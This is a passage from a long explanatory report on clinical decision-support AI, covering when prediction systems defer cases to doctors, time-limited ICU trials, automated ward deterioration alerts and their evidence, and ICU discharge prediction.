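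Like the variance, entropy depends only on p, so the woman's entropy is 0.95 no matter how many similar patients her estimate is based on. It also measures uncertainty about whether she will live, but the doctors need to decide where to treat her. The three patients in the earlier example have the same entropy because each had a 37 percent chance of survival in the ICU, yet the one whose chance would rise by 30 percentage points with ICU care hardly needs a second opinion about placement.

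A better rule is to defer when the uncertainty interval includes the decision threshold. If the burden is 5 points, the system would defer the woman's case if the interval for her benefit from the ICU ran from −8 to 32 points, and decide it if the interval ran from 6 to 18.

In an early example, *A Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty in chemotherapy patients* (2023), Fanconi, de Hond and colleagues used the records of 8,439 people with cancer to model the risk of an emergency visit or hospital admission within 30 days of starting chemotherapy. They set the threshold at 16 percent, roughly the share of patients who had such an event. When they deferred every patient whose estimate was within one standard deviation of the threshold, the model classified 72 percent of patients automatically. With the 95 percent interval instead, it classified 54 percent. Other thresholds and intervals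 gave shares from 28 to 93 percent, so the amount of work such a system saves doctors depends heavily on its designers' choices.

The rule can also treat groups of patients differently. In the model discussed earlier, the typical standard deviation was 6.5 percentage points for Black patients and 3.9 for White patients, so a Black patient with the same estimated risk would be more likely to be deferred to a doctor. That could mean more careful attention or a longer wait. Fanconi and colleagues had no doctors decide the deferred cases, so their study cannot show which would happen, or whether deferral improved any decision.

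Whether the interval crosses the threshold is also a poor guide to how much harm a wrong choice could do. If the woman's benefit were between 4 and 6 points, the interval would cross her threshold of 5, but the wrong choice would leave her at most 1 point worse off. A system that compared the expected gain from delaying with the harm would place her immediately.

### Learning to defer

Neither rule considers whether the clinician would do any better. Learning to defer adds this. Developers train the system on past cases that include both the outcome and the clinician's decision, and the system learns to predict its own errors and the clinician's. It defers when

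expected loss if the system decides > expected loss if the clinician decides + cost of the hand-over

Suppose 100 patients fall into two equal groups, and ignore the cost of the hand-over:

| Patients | System's error rate by its own estimate | System's true error rate | Doctor's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 frail patients with common illnesses | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| 50 strong patients with a rare illness | 5% | 15% | 5% |

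If the system decides every case, it makes 22.5 errors on average. The doctor alone would make 20. A system that defers whenever it estimates its chance of error at above 20 percent hands over the frail patients, and the total rises to 25 because the doctor gets the cases that the system handles better. A system that has learned to defer hands over the patients with the rare illness instead, and the total falls to 17.5.

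The method needs many decisions by clinicians and some way to tell who was right. A later test may show who was right about a diagnosis, but none can do so for a placement, so both losses still depend on the same doubtful estimates of treatment benefit. The system also learns about the doctors who worked on the training cases, and the doctor on duty may be better or worse.

Doctors can be badly wrong about survival. Rußwurm (2025), in *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine*, cites a study of ICU patients with obstructive lung disease in which clinicians expected 10 percent to survive, but 40 percent did. If a system handed such cases to the same clinicians, they could withhold treatment that would have saved some of the patients.

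### CURA and the patients it would not defer

Wang and colleagues tested deferral by entropy on five tasks using CURA, a method for training language models that they published in April 2026. The table compares CURA with the same language model without the additional training. To calculate the average error, researchers rank patients by how certain the model is about each one, let the model handle a growing share of them, starting with the most certain, and average its error rate over all the shares. In the figures below, an error is assumed to be a wrong yes-or-no prediction, which is the usual definition. A model that always predicted "no" would then have an average error about equal to the outcome's frequency.

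| Outcome | Frequency | CURA's AUC | Average error without CURA | Average error with CURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.89 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.89 | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.64 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| More than a day in the ICU | 2.50% | 0.58 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.59 | 0.7% | 0.6% |

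CURA lowered the error on every task. Compared with always predicting "no", it did much better for deaths after discharge but worse for long ICU stays, the task closest to placement. The results for long stays varied a good deal between test groups.

Wang and colleagues also measured false reassurance, the share of patients with the outcome to whom the model had given both a risk and an uncertainty below 0.1. They measured uncertainty by entropy, so both values are below 0.1 only when the estimated risk is below about 1.3 percent. CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five tasks. For death in hospital, a method that repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off had a slightly lower rate.

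To be useful, a model must rarely give false reassurance and must also identify patients whose cases it can safely handle without a clinician. A model that gave every patient a 5 percent risk would never falsely reassure anyone, but it would not identify any such patients. Wang and colleagues therefore plotted how many deaths within seven days the system would miss, per 1,000 patients it handled, as the number it handled increased. Over most of the range, CURA missed fewer deaths than the other methods for the same amount of automation. They published this result as curves, without listing the values.

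Any such figure depends on how sick the patients are. With a death rate of 0.88 percent, even a system that labelled every patient safe would miss only about 9 deaths per 1,000 patients. Among patients like the woman, 630 in 1,000 die within six months, so a good result across a whole hospital's patients is weak evidence about her case. The models also use discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so the study does not show that CURA would defer the right patients on arrival.

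### Time-limited trials

When a patient's outlook is uncertain at admission, intensive care doctors can use a time-limited trial. Kruser, Ashana and colleagues (2024) defined the term for the American Thoracic Society in *Defining the Time-limited Trial for Patients with Critical Illness*, after surveying 100 people with relevant expertise. Clinicians and the patient or her family agree to use life support for a set time. Her response then informs whether they continue, change to comfort care alone or extend the trial.

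All intensive care is a trial of sorts, since staff watch whether it works. According to Kruser and colleagues, a formal trial differs in that clinicians propose the plan openly and the patient or family can agree to it. *Between doing everything or letting go* (Ten and Tsai, 2026) illustrates what can happen without such an agreement. It describes a young man whose brain showed no meaningful recovery after a cardiac arrest. His father wanted treatment to continue, his mother feared that her son would not have wanted it, and his wife could not decide.

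The woman's doctors might propose a trial of five days in the ICU, with a ventilator if she needs one. They would agree with her and her daughter on a few signs of recovery that anyone can check. Rußwurm suggests signs such as coming off the ventilator, no longer needing drugs to maintain blood pressure, and waking properly. During the trial she would receive full intensive care, including every treatment her condition called for, and staff would review her condition daily. Rußwurm advises against a trial when the outlook is already hopeless, because there is no doubt left to resolve.

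How long to continue a trial of intensive care depends on how quickly the outlook becomes clearer. Rußwurm reports that one study found four days best for patients with advanced solid tumors, while experts generally suggest about seven days for ICU patients. *When and for Whom Does Intensive Care Unit Admission Change the Prognosis* allows up to 8 to 12 days for blood cancers or less severe acute illness. After a brain injury, a trial can last weeks or months, according to *Recommendations for time-limited trial in neurocritical care*.

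In another study that Rußwurm cites, predictions for patients over 80 improved only until day seven, and about 30 percent of the uncertainty remained. The woman's doctors would therefore know more after a week than they do from tonight's estimate, but they might still be unsure. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* also considers repeated assessments more reliable than a single prediction.

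A prognostic model can contribute to these reviews, but a review on day five needs a model built and tested on patients who were still in the ICU on that day. A model built for use at admission would give inaccurate estimates because treatment has already changed the patient's measurements. Rußwurm describes a model that reached an AUC of 0.85 after 48 hours, but considers even this too imprecise to justify ending an individual's treatment.

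At the review meeting, the doctors, the woman if she is able, and her daughter compare her condition with the agreed signs. Experts differ somewhat on how firm the deadline is. *Admission to intensive care* describes a trial in which staff withdraw treatment at the time limit if it is failing. Kruser and colleagues allow an extension, and cite a study in which clinicians saw families' requests for more time as an obstacle. Under the rule for waiting, an extension makes sense if a few more days could change the decision. Two more days might settle the decision if her signs are mixed on day five, but more time would probably only add to the burden if several organs are failing despite full treatment.

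### Do time-limited trials help?

The main evidence on time-limited trials comes from *Evaluation of Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* (Chang, Neville and colleagues, 2021), a study at three public hospitals in Los Angeles County. The researchers trained ICU doctors to offer these trials as the normal way of planning care and had them practice with actors playing relatives. They compared 113 patients from before the training with 96 from after it. All were patients whom doctors thought unlikely to benefit from intensive care but who continued with it after the first discussions.

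| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose families had a formal meeting | 60% | 96% |
| Median day of the first meeting | 5.5 | 1 |
| Observed meetings that named signs of improvement | 21% | 88% |
| Patients on a ventilator through a tube | 86% | 73% |
| Median ICU stay | 8.7 days | 7.4 days |
| Deaths in hospital | 58.4% | 58.3% |

The median ICU stay fell from 10.1 to 7.4 days among patients who died but hardly changed among survivors. Chang and colleagues suggest that the trials shortened treatment mainly for patients it could not save. That is plausible, but with so few patients, chance could hide a true difference in mortality of about 13 percentage points in either direction. Other changes at the hospitals could also have shortened stays, and Chang and colleagues could not separate the effect of the trials from the effect of earlier meetings. Families who returned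 the survey were about equally satisfied before and after.

Rußwurm's search in March 2024 found no other prospective study of what time-limited trials achieve. Most work since then has examined how doctors use them. According to a summary by JoVE, *Characterizing the Use of Time-Limited Trials in Patients With Acute Respiratory Failure* (Moy, Law and colleagues, 2024) found that 36 of 176 patients who had spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator at one American center had a time-limited trial. *The ICU Care Plan* (Mortenson, McCartney and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a tool to support such trials for older adults. *Optimising time-limited trials in acute respiratory failure*, a study plan from December 2025, notes that clinicians still have little evidence on how to run these trials and that practice varies widely.

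A larger study will not settle whether time-limited trials work either, because it is observational and doctors will still choose who gets one. *Optimizing Time-Limited Trials of Mechanical Ventilation in Acute Respiratory Failure*, Tundra Space's copy of the study's registry entry, lists 7,818 planned participants and a completion date of March 2028. For now, the case for offering the woman a trial rests more on the value of a reversible choice than on proof of better outcomes.

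### What clinicians see, and what they do with it

A hand-over helps only if the clinician understands why she has received the case, and most tools give her little information about this. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 deployed tools in papers published up to March 2024. They counted a tool as deployed if clinicians used it, researchers had tested it in practice, or its makers had put it online. Ninety of the tools expressed some uncertainty, but 68 of these gave only a probability, such as "risk 70 percent". Only a few gave an interval around the result.

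Even the probability itself can be unclear. One tool in the review reports a 31 percent risk of sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Gray and colleagues point out that this could mean 31 percent of similar patients have the disorder, the patient has it on 31 percent of nights, or it affects 31 percent of her time asleep. Many tools add a label such as "high risk", which a doctor may take as an instruction. Only 35 of the papers explained how the developers had chosen the cutoffs between labels, and in 17 of those the cutoffs were arbitrary.

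Only one of the 130 tools came with a test of its "unsure" answers, in which its developers checked whether those answers reduced the number of cases the model missed. The evidence for acting on predictions in general is somewhat better. Fanconi and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which radiotherapy patients whom a model had marked as high-risk received closer care and then needed less emergency and hospital treatment. That trial supports using a model to decide which patients need closer attention, but it did not test whether a system can identify cases where its predictions are doubtful.

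Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A clinician may follow wrong advice that she would have rejected on her own, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Deferral could make the second mistake more likely, because when a system flags its doubtful cases, clinicians may assume that it is right about the rest. Suppose that it makes 20 unflagged errors in 1,000 cases. A doctor who examines every patient with equal care might catch 16 of them. If she comes to rely on the flags and catches only 6, the number of these errors that reach patients rises from 4 to 14. Better decisions on the flagged cases would have to make up for the 10 additional errors.

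A hospital can test how doctors use the estimate before it relies on the system. It can randomly assign doctors to decide the same past cases without the estimate, with the estimate alone, or with the estimate, its uncertainty interval and a flag for doubtful cases. The cases should include some in which the model is confidently wrong, because a test with only correct estimates can't show whether doctors trust the model too much. In daily use, doctors can record their own judgment before they see the estimate. These records can also help train the system to recognize when to defer to a doctor.

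### When the hand-over fails

None of the rules for deferral will catch an error when the system is confident and has no data that could predict the error, such as one caused by a slipped oxygen sensor. The hospital therefore needs checks that do not depend on the model's confidence. Software can defer any case with an impossible reading, a missing key result or a patient older than any in the training data. Staff can also review a random sample of the cases the system did not defer, but finding rare errors this way takes many reviews. If 1 percent of those cases are wrong, a review of 200 will find two errors on average but has a 13 percent chance of finding none.

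A clinician must also be available to review deferred cases. Suppose a hospital has 40 patients to place overnight and one doctor who needs 20 minutes for each case she reviews. At the two deferral rates in Fanconi and colleagues' main example, 28 and 46 percent, she would receive about 11 or 18 cases, which would take nearly four hours or six hours. If the cases arrive together, many patients at the end of the queue will lose more from the delay than they could gain from her judgment. An uncertainty limit that works on a weekday morning may therefore defer too many cases at night. The system should account for the current wait and rank deferred patients by how much they stand to lose, which may give a different order from ranking them by the uncertainty of their estimates.

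If the system defers the woman's case and nobody responds, she stays in the emergency department with an oxygen mask and perhaps a check every few hours. The deferral in effect assigns her to ward care, although no one has compared that with the ICU. Researchers who count deferred cases as safe overlook that the outcome depends on what happens before the clinician arrives.

Each deferral should therefore include a temporary plan. For the woman, this means continuing her oxygen and antibiotics, treating her breathlessness, and watching her continuously or at least hourly, as in an ICU. Nobody should send her home or withhold a treatment merely because the system's estimate is uncertain. If she has already refused a breathing tube, that refusal still applies while she waits. The plan should name the doctor responsible and set a deadline, such as 30 minutes, after which the case goes to a second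 doctor. If her breathing fails before either arrives, staff should begin whatever life support she has not refused, because she could otherwise die waiting for a decision, and doctors can still stop a ventilator the next day.

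## Automatic escalation on the ward

If the woman goes to an ordinary ward tonight, her safety depends on how soon someone notices her getting worse. A ward nurse may check her only every four hours, and in the emergency department her breathing became much harder within that time. Escalation means moving a patient to closer attention or more intensive treatment. On most wards it begins when a nurse sees a change and calls the rapid response team. Many hospitals now also run software that scores every ward patient day and night, and in some it alerts the team directly.

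### From a score to a bedside visit

The most widely available of these scores in the United States is the Epic Deterioration Index, which Epic Systems builds into its electronic records. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a logistic regression that turns 31 measurements into a score from 0 to 100. The score is not a percentage risk. At Stanford's hospital, about 1 in 5 patients who scored above 65 needed a rapid response team or an unplanned ICU transfer 6 to 18 hours later.

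Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina built their own model instead. The table compares their settings with those of three other programs. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, updated the Duke settings in April 2026. The settings for RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey come from Pennic, and those for Kaiser Permanente in Northern California come from *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020).

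| | Duke | RWJBarnabas | Kaiser | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Own machine learning model | Epic index | Own logistic regression | Epic index |
| New score | Every 20 minutes | Every 15 minutes | Every hour | Every 15 minutes |
| Alert when | 12-hour risk passes a set threshold | Score is above 60 | 12-hour risk is 8% or more | Score is 65 or more |
| Who receives it first | A response team nurse | The rapid response team | A nurse who works remotely | Ward doctors, later nurses too |

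Frequent recalculation adds little when there are no new measurements. If a nurse measures the woman's vital signs every four hours, a score that updates every 15 minutes uses the same data 16 times, unless a laboratory result arrives in between. Recalculating often also gives the software more chances to raise a false alarm. In data from Yale New Haven's hospitals, the Epic index was at or above 54 in 1.8 percent of observations, but reached that level at some point in 10.5 percent of hospital stays.

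Repeated alerts about one patient are a nuisance, so most systems silence them for a time. After a page about a patient, Duke's system sends no more about that patient for six hours. The nurses who receive the pages helped lengthen this period from the original four hours. RWJBarnabas blocks an alert if the patient has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. But the woman's breathing worsened in four hours, so a six-hour silence could cover her whole decline. A system could end the silence early if the score rises by a set amount.

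Duke and RWJBarnabas send no alerts about patients on comfort care. Kaiser does not score these patients, but it does score those who have refused all or part of resuscitation. The distinction is sensible because a patient who refuses a breathing tube may still want a doctor to treat her falling oxygen level.

Hospitals also respond to the alert in different ways. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, a nurse reads the patient's chart and then makes a brief bedside assessment. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team and confers with the attending physician. If the nurse is only concerned, she tells the bedside nurse and the doctor on call. Either way, she adds the patient to her rounds for the next 24 hours. At Kaiser, remote nurses review the chart and then contact the ward's rapid response nurse, who examines the patient and calls the patient's doctor. The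 doctor can start a rescue plan, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. Kaiser's rapid response nurses are on duty at all hours and have no regular patients, an arrangement many hospitals could not afford.

### How many alarms are false

Three quantities determine what share of alarms are true. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients who trigger an alarm, specificity is the share of other patients who don't, and prevalence is the share of all patients who deteriorate. Then

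share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, October 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at the Yale New Haven hospitals. It counted a patient as deteriorating if she died on the ward or moved to the ICU within 24 hours. Its figures imply that about 1.1 percent of patients were deteriorating at any one time. The table applies the sensitivity and specificity of three of the scores to 10,000 ward patients, 110 of whom will deteriorate. NEWS is the British vital-signs score, which a nurse can add up by hand, and eCART is a machine learning model.

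| Score and threshold | Deteriorating patients found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic index, 54 | 27 | 158 | 14% |
| Epic index, 41 | 56 | 841 | 6% |
| NEWS, 7 | 35 | 148 | 19% |
| NEWS, 5 | 57 | 544 | 9% |
| eCART, 97 | 47 | 158 | 23% |
| eCART, 94 | 57 | 277 | 17% |

Most alarms are false even at a specificity above 98 percent, because so few patients deteriorate. Lowering the Epic threshold from 54 to 41 detects 29 more of the 110 patients who deteriorated, but adds more than 20 false alarms for each extra patient detected.

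NEWS, the simple British score, did better than the Epic index at both thresholds and gave more warning. At the higher thresholds, the median time between the first alarm and the deterioration was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS and 1 for the Epic index. The Epic index's median is low largely because it missed nearly half of the stays in which a patient deteriorated, and Edelson and colleagues counted missed cases as zero hours of warning. Two of the researchers earn royalties from eCART but have no such stake in NEWS, so eCART's lead needs confirmation by others.

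*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026), a Danish study of about 2.1 million hospital stays, found a smaller benefit from machine learning. A complex model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did. Among patients whose NEWS was already 7 or more, it identified 78.1 more per 10,000. The study was retrospective, but the formula would lead us to expect this pattern, since a better model can identify more additional deaths where more patients are dying.

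For the same reason, it makes sense to restrict alerts to sicker patients, as Duke does by running its system on intermediate units. If 10 percent of patients deteriorated instead of 1.1 percent, the Epic index at a threshold of 54 would correctly flag 242 of every 10,000 patients and raise 144 false alarms, so 63 percent of its alarms would be true. The real percentage would probably be lower, because sick patients who remain stable also have abnormal readings.

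### The price of a low threshold

Whether 20 false alarms are too many depends on what staff do in response to an alarm. By the formula given earlier, Kaiser's 8 percent threshold is right if the benefit of visiting a patient who is about to deteriorate is 11.5 times the harm of an unnecessary visit. An unnecessary visit may wake the patient and take half an hour of a nurse's time, so a low threshold seems reasonable. The same threshold would be a poor one for sending patients straight to the ICU, because of every 100 patients with an 8 percent risk, 92 would bear the burden of intensive care although they were not about to deteriorate.

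But the harm of an unnecessary visit grows with the number of visits. Suppose one nurse answers all the calls, each visit takes 30 minutes, and calls arrive at random. If the nurse is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait is

30 × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ)) minutes

With 10 calls in a 12-hour shift, the nurse is busy 42 percent of the time and a patient waits 11 minutes on average. With 20 calls, the nurse is busy 83 percent of the time and the average wait is 75 minutes. Doubling the calls makes the wait about seven times as long, including for patients who really are deteriorating. A hospital therefore cannot base its threshold on patient risk alone. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the cutoff by staff workload. Duke Regional Hospital plans to consider its nurses' capacity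 when it sets its thresholds.

Staff may also stop responding to alerts. Duke's first automated system used NEWS, and according to DIHI it failed to reduce deaths or unexpected ICU transfers and left ward nurses with alarm fatigue. According to Escobar's account of the published results, nurses largely ignored the score. Duke's present system sends 8.7 pages a day at its main hospital, all to one charge nurse. By mid-April 2026, it had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 stays, nearly three per stay. Kaiser's threshold produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, and the remote nurses screen these before anyone on the ward hears of them.

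### The RWJBarnabas study

A study in *NEJM AI* in July 2026 suggests that automatic calls to the rapid response team can save lives. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) summarizes the results, which cover 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of its hospitals. When a patient's Epic score entered the highest band, the software notified the team directly. The team was activated in 37.5 percent of high-risk stays, up from 25.3 percent, and deaths in hospital fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent. Transfers to the ICU did not rise significantly. Pennic takes this as proof that early visits prevent unnecessary transfers, but transfers could still have risen, and the visits may have prevented some transfers while leading to others.

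The study compared high-risk patients before and after the system's introduction, without randomly assigning patients or hospitals. The hospitals did not all start at the same time. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the pilot began at the main academic hospital in May 2023 and that three more hospitals tested the system later that year. The remaining hospitals started after that.

The odds of death fell by 24 percent in the raw figures but by 18 percent after adjustment for risk, so the patients in the later period seem to have been somewhat less sick. An 18 percent fall in the odds would lower the original death rate from 23.1 percent to 19.8 percent, a benefit of about 3.3 points rather than the unadjusted 4.5.

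Starting the software on a different date at each hospital makes some other explanations for a fall in deaths less likely. A milder flu season or the end of the pandemic might lower deaths in every hospital at the same time, but is unlikely to explain a fall that comes soon after each hospital's own starting date. A staggered start still cannot separate the effect of the software from that of anything else that began at the same hospital on the same day, such as staff training.

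The kinds of patient who count as high-risk may also differ between the two periods. Suppose that 1,000 patients pass the threshold before the program and 231 of them die. Nurses then begin to record vital signs more carefully, and another 331 patients pass the threshold, of whom 5 percent die. The death rate falls to 18.6 percent even though no deaths have been prevented. Risk adjustment removes some of this error, and comparing deaths among all admitted patients would remove more. A count of hospital deaths also falls if a team's visit leads a dying patient to choose care at home, although the patient still dies.

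The researchers credit the whole program, including staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notices to the teams. Their figures support this. The program led to about 12 more team activations and, after adjustment, about 3 fewer deaths per 100 stays. If the additional visits were the only cause, more than one in four of them would have had to save a life, which is hard to believe. Earlier visits to patients whom the team would have seen anyway and better care from ward staff who had learned what to look for may also have contributed.

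### Earlier evidence from Kaiser and Stanford

Kaiser's program is larger and avoids some of these problems. Nineteen hospitals adopted it one after another between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar compared 15,487 stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 that would have triggered one had the system been running. Within 30 days, 15.8 percent of the first group and 20.4 percent of the second had died. After adjustment, the relative risk of death was 16 percent lower in the first group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 22 percent. ICU admissions also fell.

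Raw death rates were lower at all 19 hospitals after the program started. A general decline in deaths over those years could also explain this, so Escobar's analysis adjusted for trends over time. It counted deaths for 30 days, including those after discharge. It also found no significant change in how staff measured vital signs, which makes it less likely that the mix of patients flagged as high-risk had changed. Patients who never triggered an alert did no worse than before, so there was no sign that the program drew attention away from them. Across all eligible patients, the program was associated with 3 fewer deaths per 1,000.

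Escobar could not find what had changed, which is a weak point. Treatments and resuscitation orders were also much the same in the two groups, although fewer patients died without a referral to palliative care. Without a measurable difference in what staff did, it is hard to say how the alerts saved anyone, and Escobar does not rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture as the explanation.

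Researchers at Stanford used a method called regression discontinuity to compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. A patient who scores 66 is hardly sicker than one who scores 64, but only the first triggers an alert, so an abrupt difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this method to 963 patients with scores near the threshold and found that the alert lowered the risk of a rapid response call, ICU transfer or cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The confidence interval was 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could be tiny.

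The number of rapid response calls is also an ambiguous outcome. Stanford's alert went to the patient's own doctors and nurses, who were supposed to meet, agree on the likely cause and plan what to do if the patient got worse. A fall in calls could mean that they prevented emergencies, or that they dealt with problems in their meeting that the rapid response team would otherwise have handled. At RWJBarnabas, where the alert went to the rapid response team, more calls were a sign that the system was working. The two results are compatible, but a hospital that uses calls as a measure has to decide beforehand whether it wants more or fewer.

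### What randomized trials have found

Randomized trials have given mixed results. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration*, which ran on eight wards from 2007 to 2011, patients who met the alert threshold were about 5.3 times as likely as others to go to the ICU. This shows that an algorithm can identify high-risk patients, but not that alerts help them. In a later trial described by Escobar, Kollef and colleagues sent alerts to a rapid response team, much as RWJBarnabas does now. Patients went home sooner, but ICU admissions and hospital deaths did not change. The trial was far smaller than Kaiser's study, so it could have missed a moderate effect on deaths.

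The clearest success is CONCERN, a system that uses what nurses enter in the record. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use it or not. In the units that used it, 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95 percent in the others, a difference of 4 deaths per 1,000 that is close to Kaiser's 3. Sarah Rossetti, the lead researcher, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system makes nurses' expert instincts visible to the whole care team. If she is right, CONCERN may help by giving doctors new information, whereas another score calculated from vital signs would repeat what is already on the chart.

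Alerts to doctors also significantly reduced deaths within 90 days in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a trial with 15,965 patients. Software read the patients' heart tracings and warned doctors about those at high risk of dying.

A trial on an 85-bed heart ward in Virginia found no benefit from a screen showing patients' changing risk. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) randomized 10,422 visits to beds with or without the display. Staff received training but did not have to respond in any particular way. The number of hours free of emergencies was the same in both groups. However, clinicians moved 11 percent of patients into or out of the beds with a display, often choosing those beds for sicker patients, which weakened the comparison.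 The result is evidence against a passive display but provides little evidence about systems that call a team.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a Korean trial without randomization, in which 1.06 percent of patients had a cardiac arrest if staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours of an alert, against 2.07 percent if staff did not. This comparison could be badly misleading. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would be counted in the second group, so the comparison would favor a response even if responding did no good. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a better test of such a system in Korea, in which groups of patients will begin using it in random order.

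### Triage in the emergency department

Before the woman reached a doctor, a triage nurse had to decide how urgently she needed one. Software can also help with this decision. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that advises triage nurses. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. These gains are useful, but they don't show that more patients survived.

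In a Dutch trial, giving doctors a more accurate prediction of death than their own changed almost nothing. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes 1,303 emergency patients. For about half of them, doctors could see a score that predicts death within 31 days from blood tests, age and sex. The score had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' own impressions. It was higher or lower than the doctors expected in about half of cases, but they changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients. In each group, 45 patients died.

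The doctors saw the score only after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan, which may have made them less willing to change the plan. The score also came with no recommended action, unlike an alert that sends a nurse to the bedside. A doctor who learns that a patient is more likely to die than she thought still has to work out what would help, and she may already be doing all of it. If the score never changes her decisions, it has no value in the sense used earlier, however accurate it is.

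### What uncertainty would add to an alert

All four programs in the first table trigger alerts from a single number. Duke's page gives the patient's bed, the word "HIGH" and the time of the prediction, with no range. Stanford's designers chose to hide the exact score because the model's AUC there was only 0.70, and they worried that staff would think a patient with a score of 80 was in more danger than one with a score of 70. Staff instead saw that flagged patients had a 1 in 5 chance of needing urgent help. That figure is accurate for the group, but nurses cannot use it to tell a well-supported alert from one that depends on a doubtful reading.

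An interval would add little to the decision to visit a patient. As with the choice of a bed, only the average risk matters if the staff must act now, and a visit takes little time. Uncertainty is more useful for deciding when to measure again. Suppose two ward patients each have an estimated risk of 6 percent, just below Kaiser's threshold of 8 percent. The first has a full set of recent readings, but nobody has counted the second patient's breaths for five hours. If her breathing is normal, which is 70 percent likely, her risk is 2 percent, and if it is fast, her risk is about 15 percent. The average is about 6 percent, so neither patient triggers an alert. But a one-minute count would have a 30 percent chance of showing that the second patient's risk is nearly twice the threshold.

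A system could therefore prompt the ward nurse to take a new reading whenever replacing a missing or old one might move the patient's score across the threshold, and call the team only if the new score justified it. This would find some patients whom the present systems overlook and spare the team some false alarms from slipped sensors. It would also create work, because readings on a ward are often hours old, so the requests would need their own limit. It would be simpler to add the age of the key readings to the page. Duke plans to add signs of why a patient may be deteriorating, which would help the nurse decide what to check first.

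The interval matters more if the software does more than send a nurse. A bedside visit helps resolve doubt about the patient and is easy to reverse. Moving the woman to the ICU uses a scarce bed and exposes her to the harms of intensive care. The deterioration scores predict that something will go wrong on the ward, but they do not estimate whether she would benefit from intensive care, so they are a much better reason to examine her than to move her without an examination.

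## Leaving intensive care or hospital, and sharing scarce beds

Suppose the woman went to the ICU, spent four days on a ventilator and now breathes on her own with a little oxygen. On the sixth morning, her doctors have to decide whether she can move to the ward.

When software wrongly helps to move a patient out of the ICU, the mistake is harder to notice than a false alarm on the ward, because the move ends the hourly checks that would have revealed it. A nurse who responds to a false alarm can see within minutes that the patient is well. If the woman starts to get worse at a random moment, the next check is half an hour away on average in the ICU and two hours away on a ward with checks every four hours. If she is at home, clinicians may not know until she or her daughter calls for help.

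*AI-Driven Predictions of Readmission and Mortality for Improved Discharge Decisions* cites rates of unplanned return to the ICU of 1.9 percent within 24 hours of leaving and 4.5 percent within 72 hours, so most of these returns happen after the first day. Staying too long also does harm, because it exposes patients to infections and stress and keeps beds from others. Hospitals have little evidence about which procedures make leaving the ICU safer. *Variation in rates of ICU readmissions and post-ICU in-hospital mortality* studied 75 Dutch ICUs and found that none of the discharge practices it examined was associated with returns to the ICU or later deaths in hospital.

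### What a discharge tool should predict

Designers of a discharge tool have to choose an outcome to predict, a period, a threshold and a person who confirms the move. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) combine return to the ICU and death into one outcome, because either may mean that the patient left too early. A tool that predicted only returns would count patients who died without returning as successful discharges. Of the study's 44,837 patients in three Dutch hospitals, 2,494 returned within seven days and another 473 died without returning.

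Returns make up 84 percent of the events in the combined outcome, so a model can score well while predicting deaths poorly. A return may also result from good care, if ward staff noticed a decline and acted in time. Badawi and Breslow (2012), in *Readmissions and Death after ICU Discharge*, built separate models for the two outcomes from the records of more than 400 ICUs. Separate estimates are more useful to the woman's doctors, who may accept a moderate risk that she will return to intensive care but not the same risk that she will die on the ward.

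The length of the period matters because a problem on the first night is more likely than one on the sixth day to result from moving the patient too early. A seven-day period includes infections that develop slowly, but also new illnesses that another day in the ICU would not have prevented.

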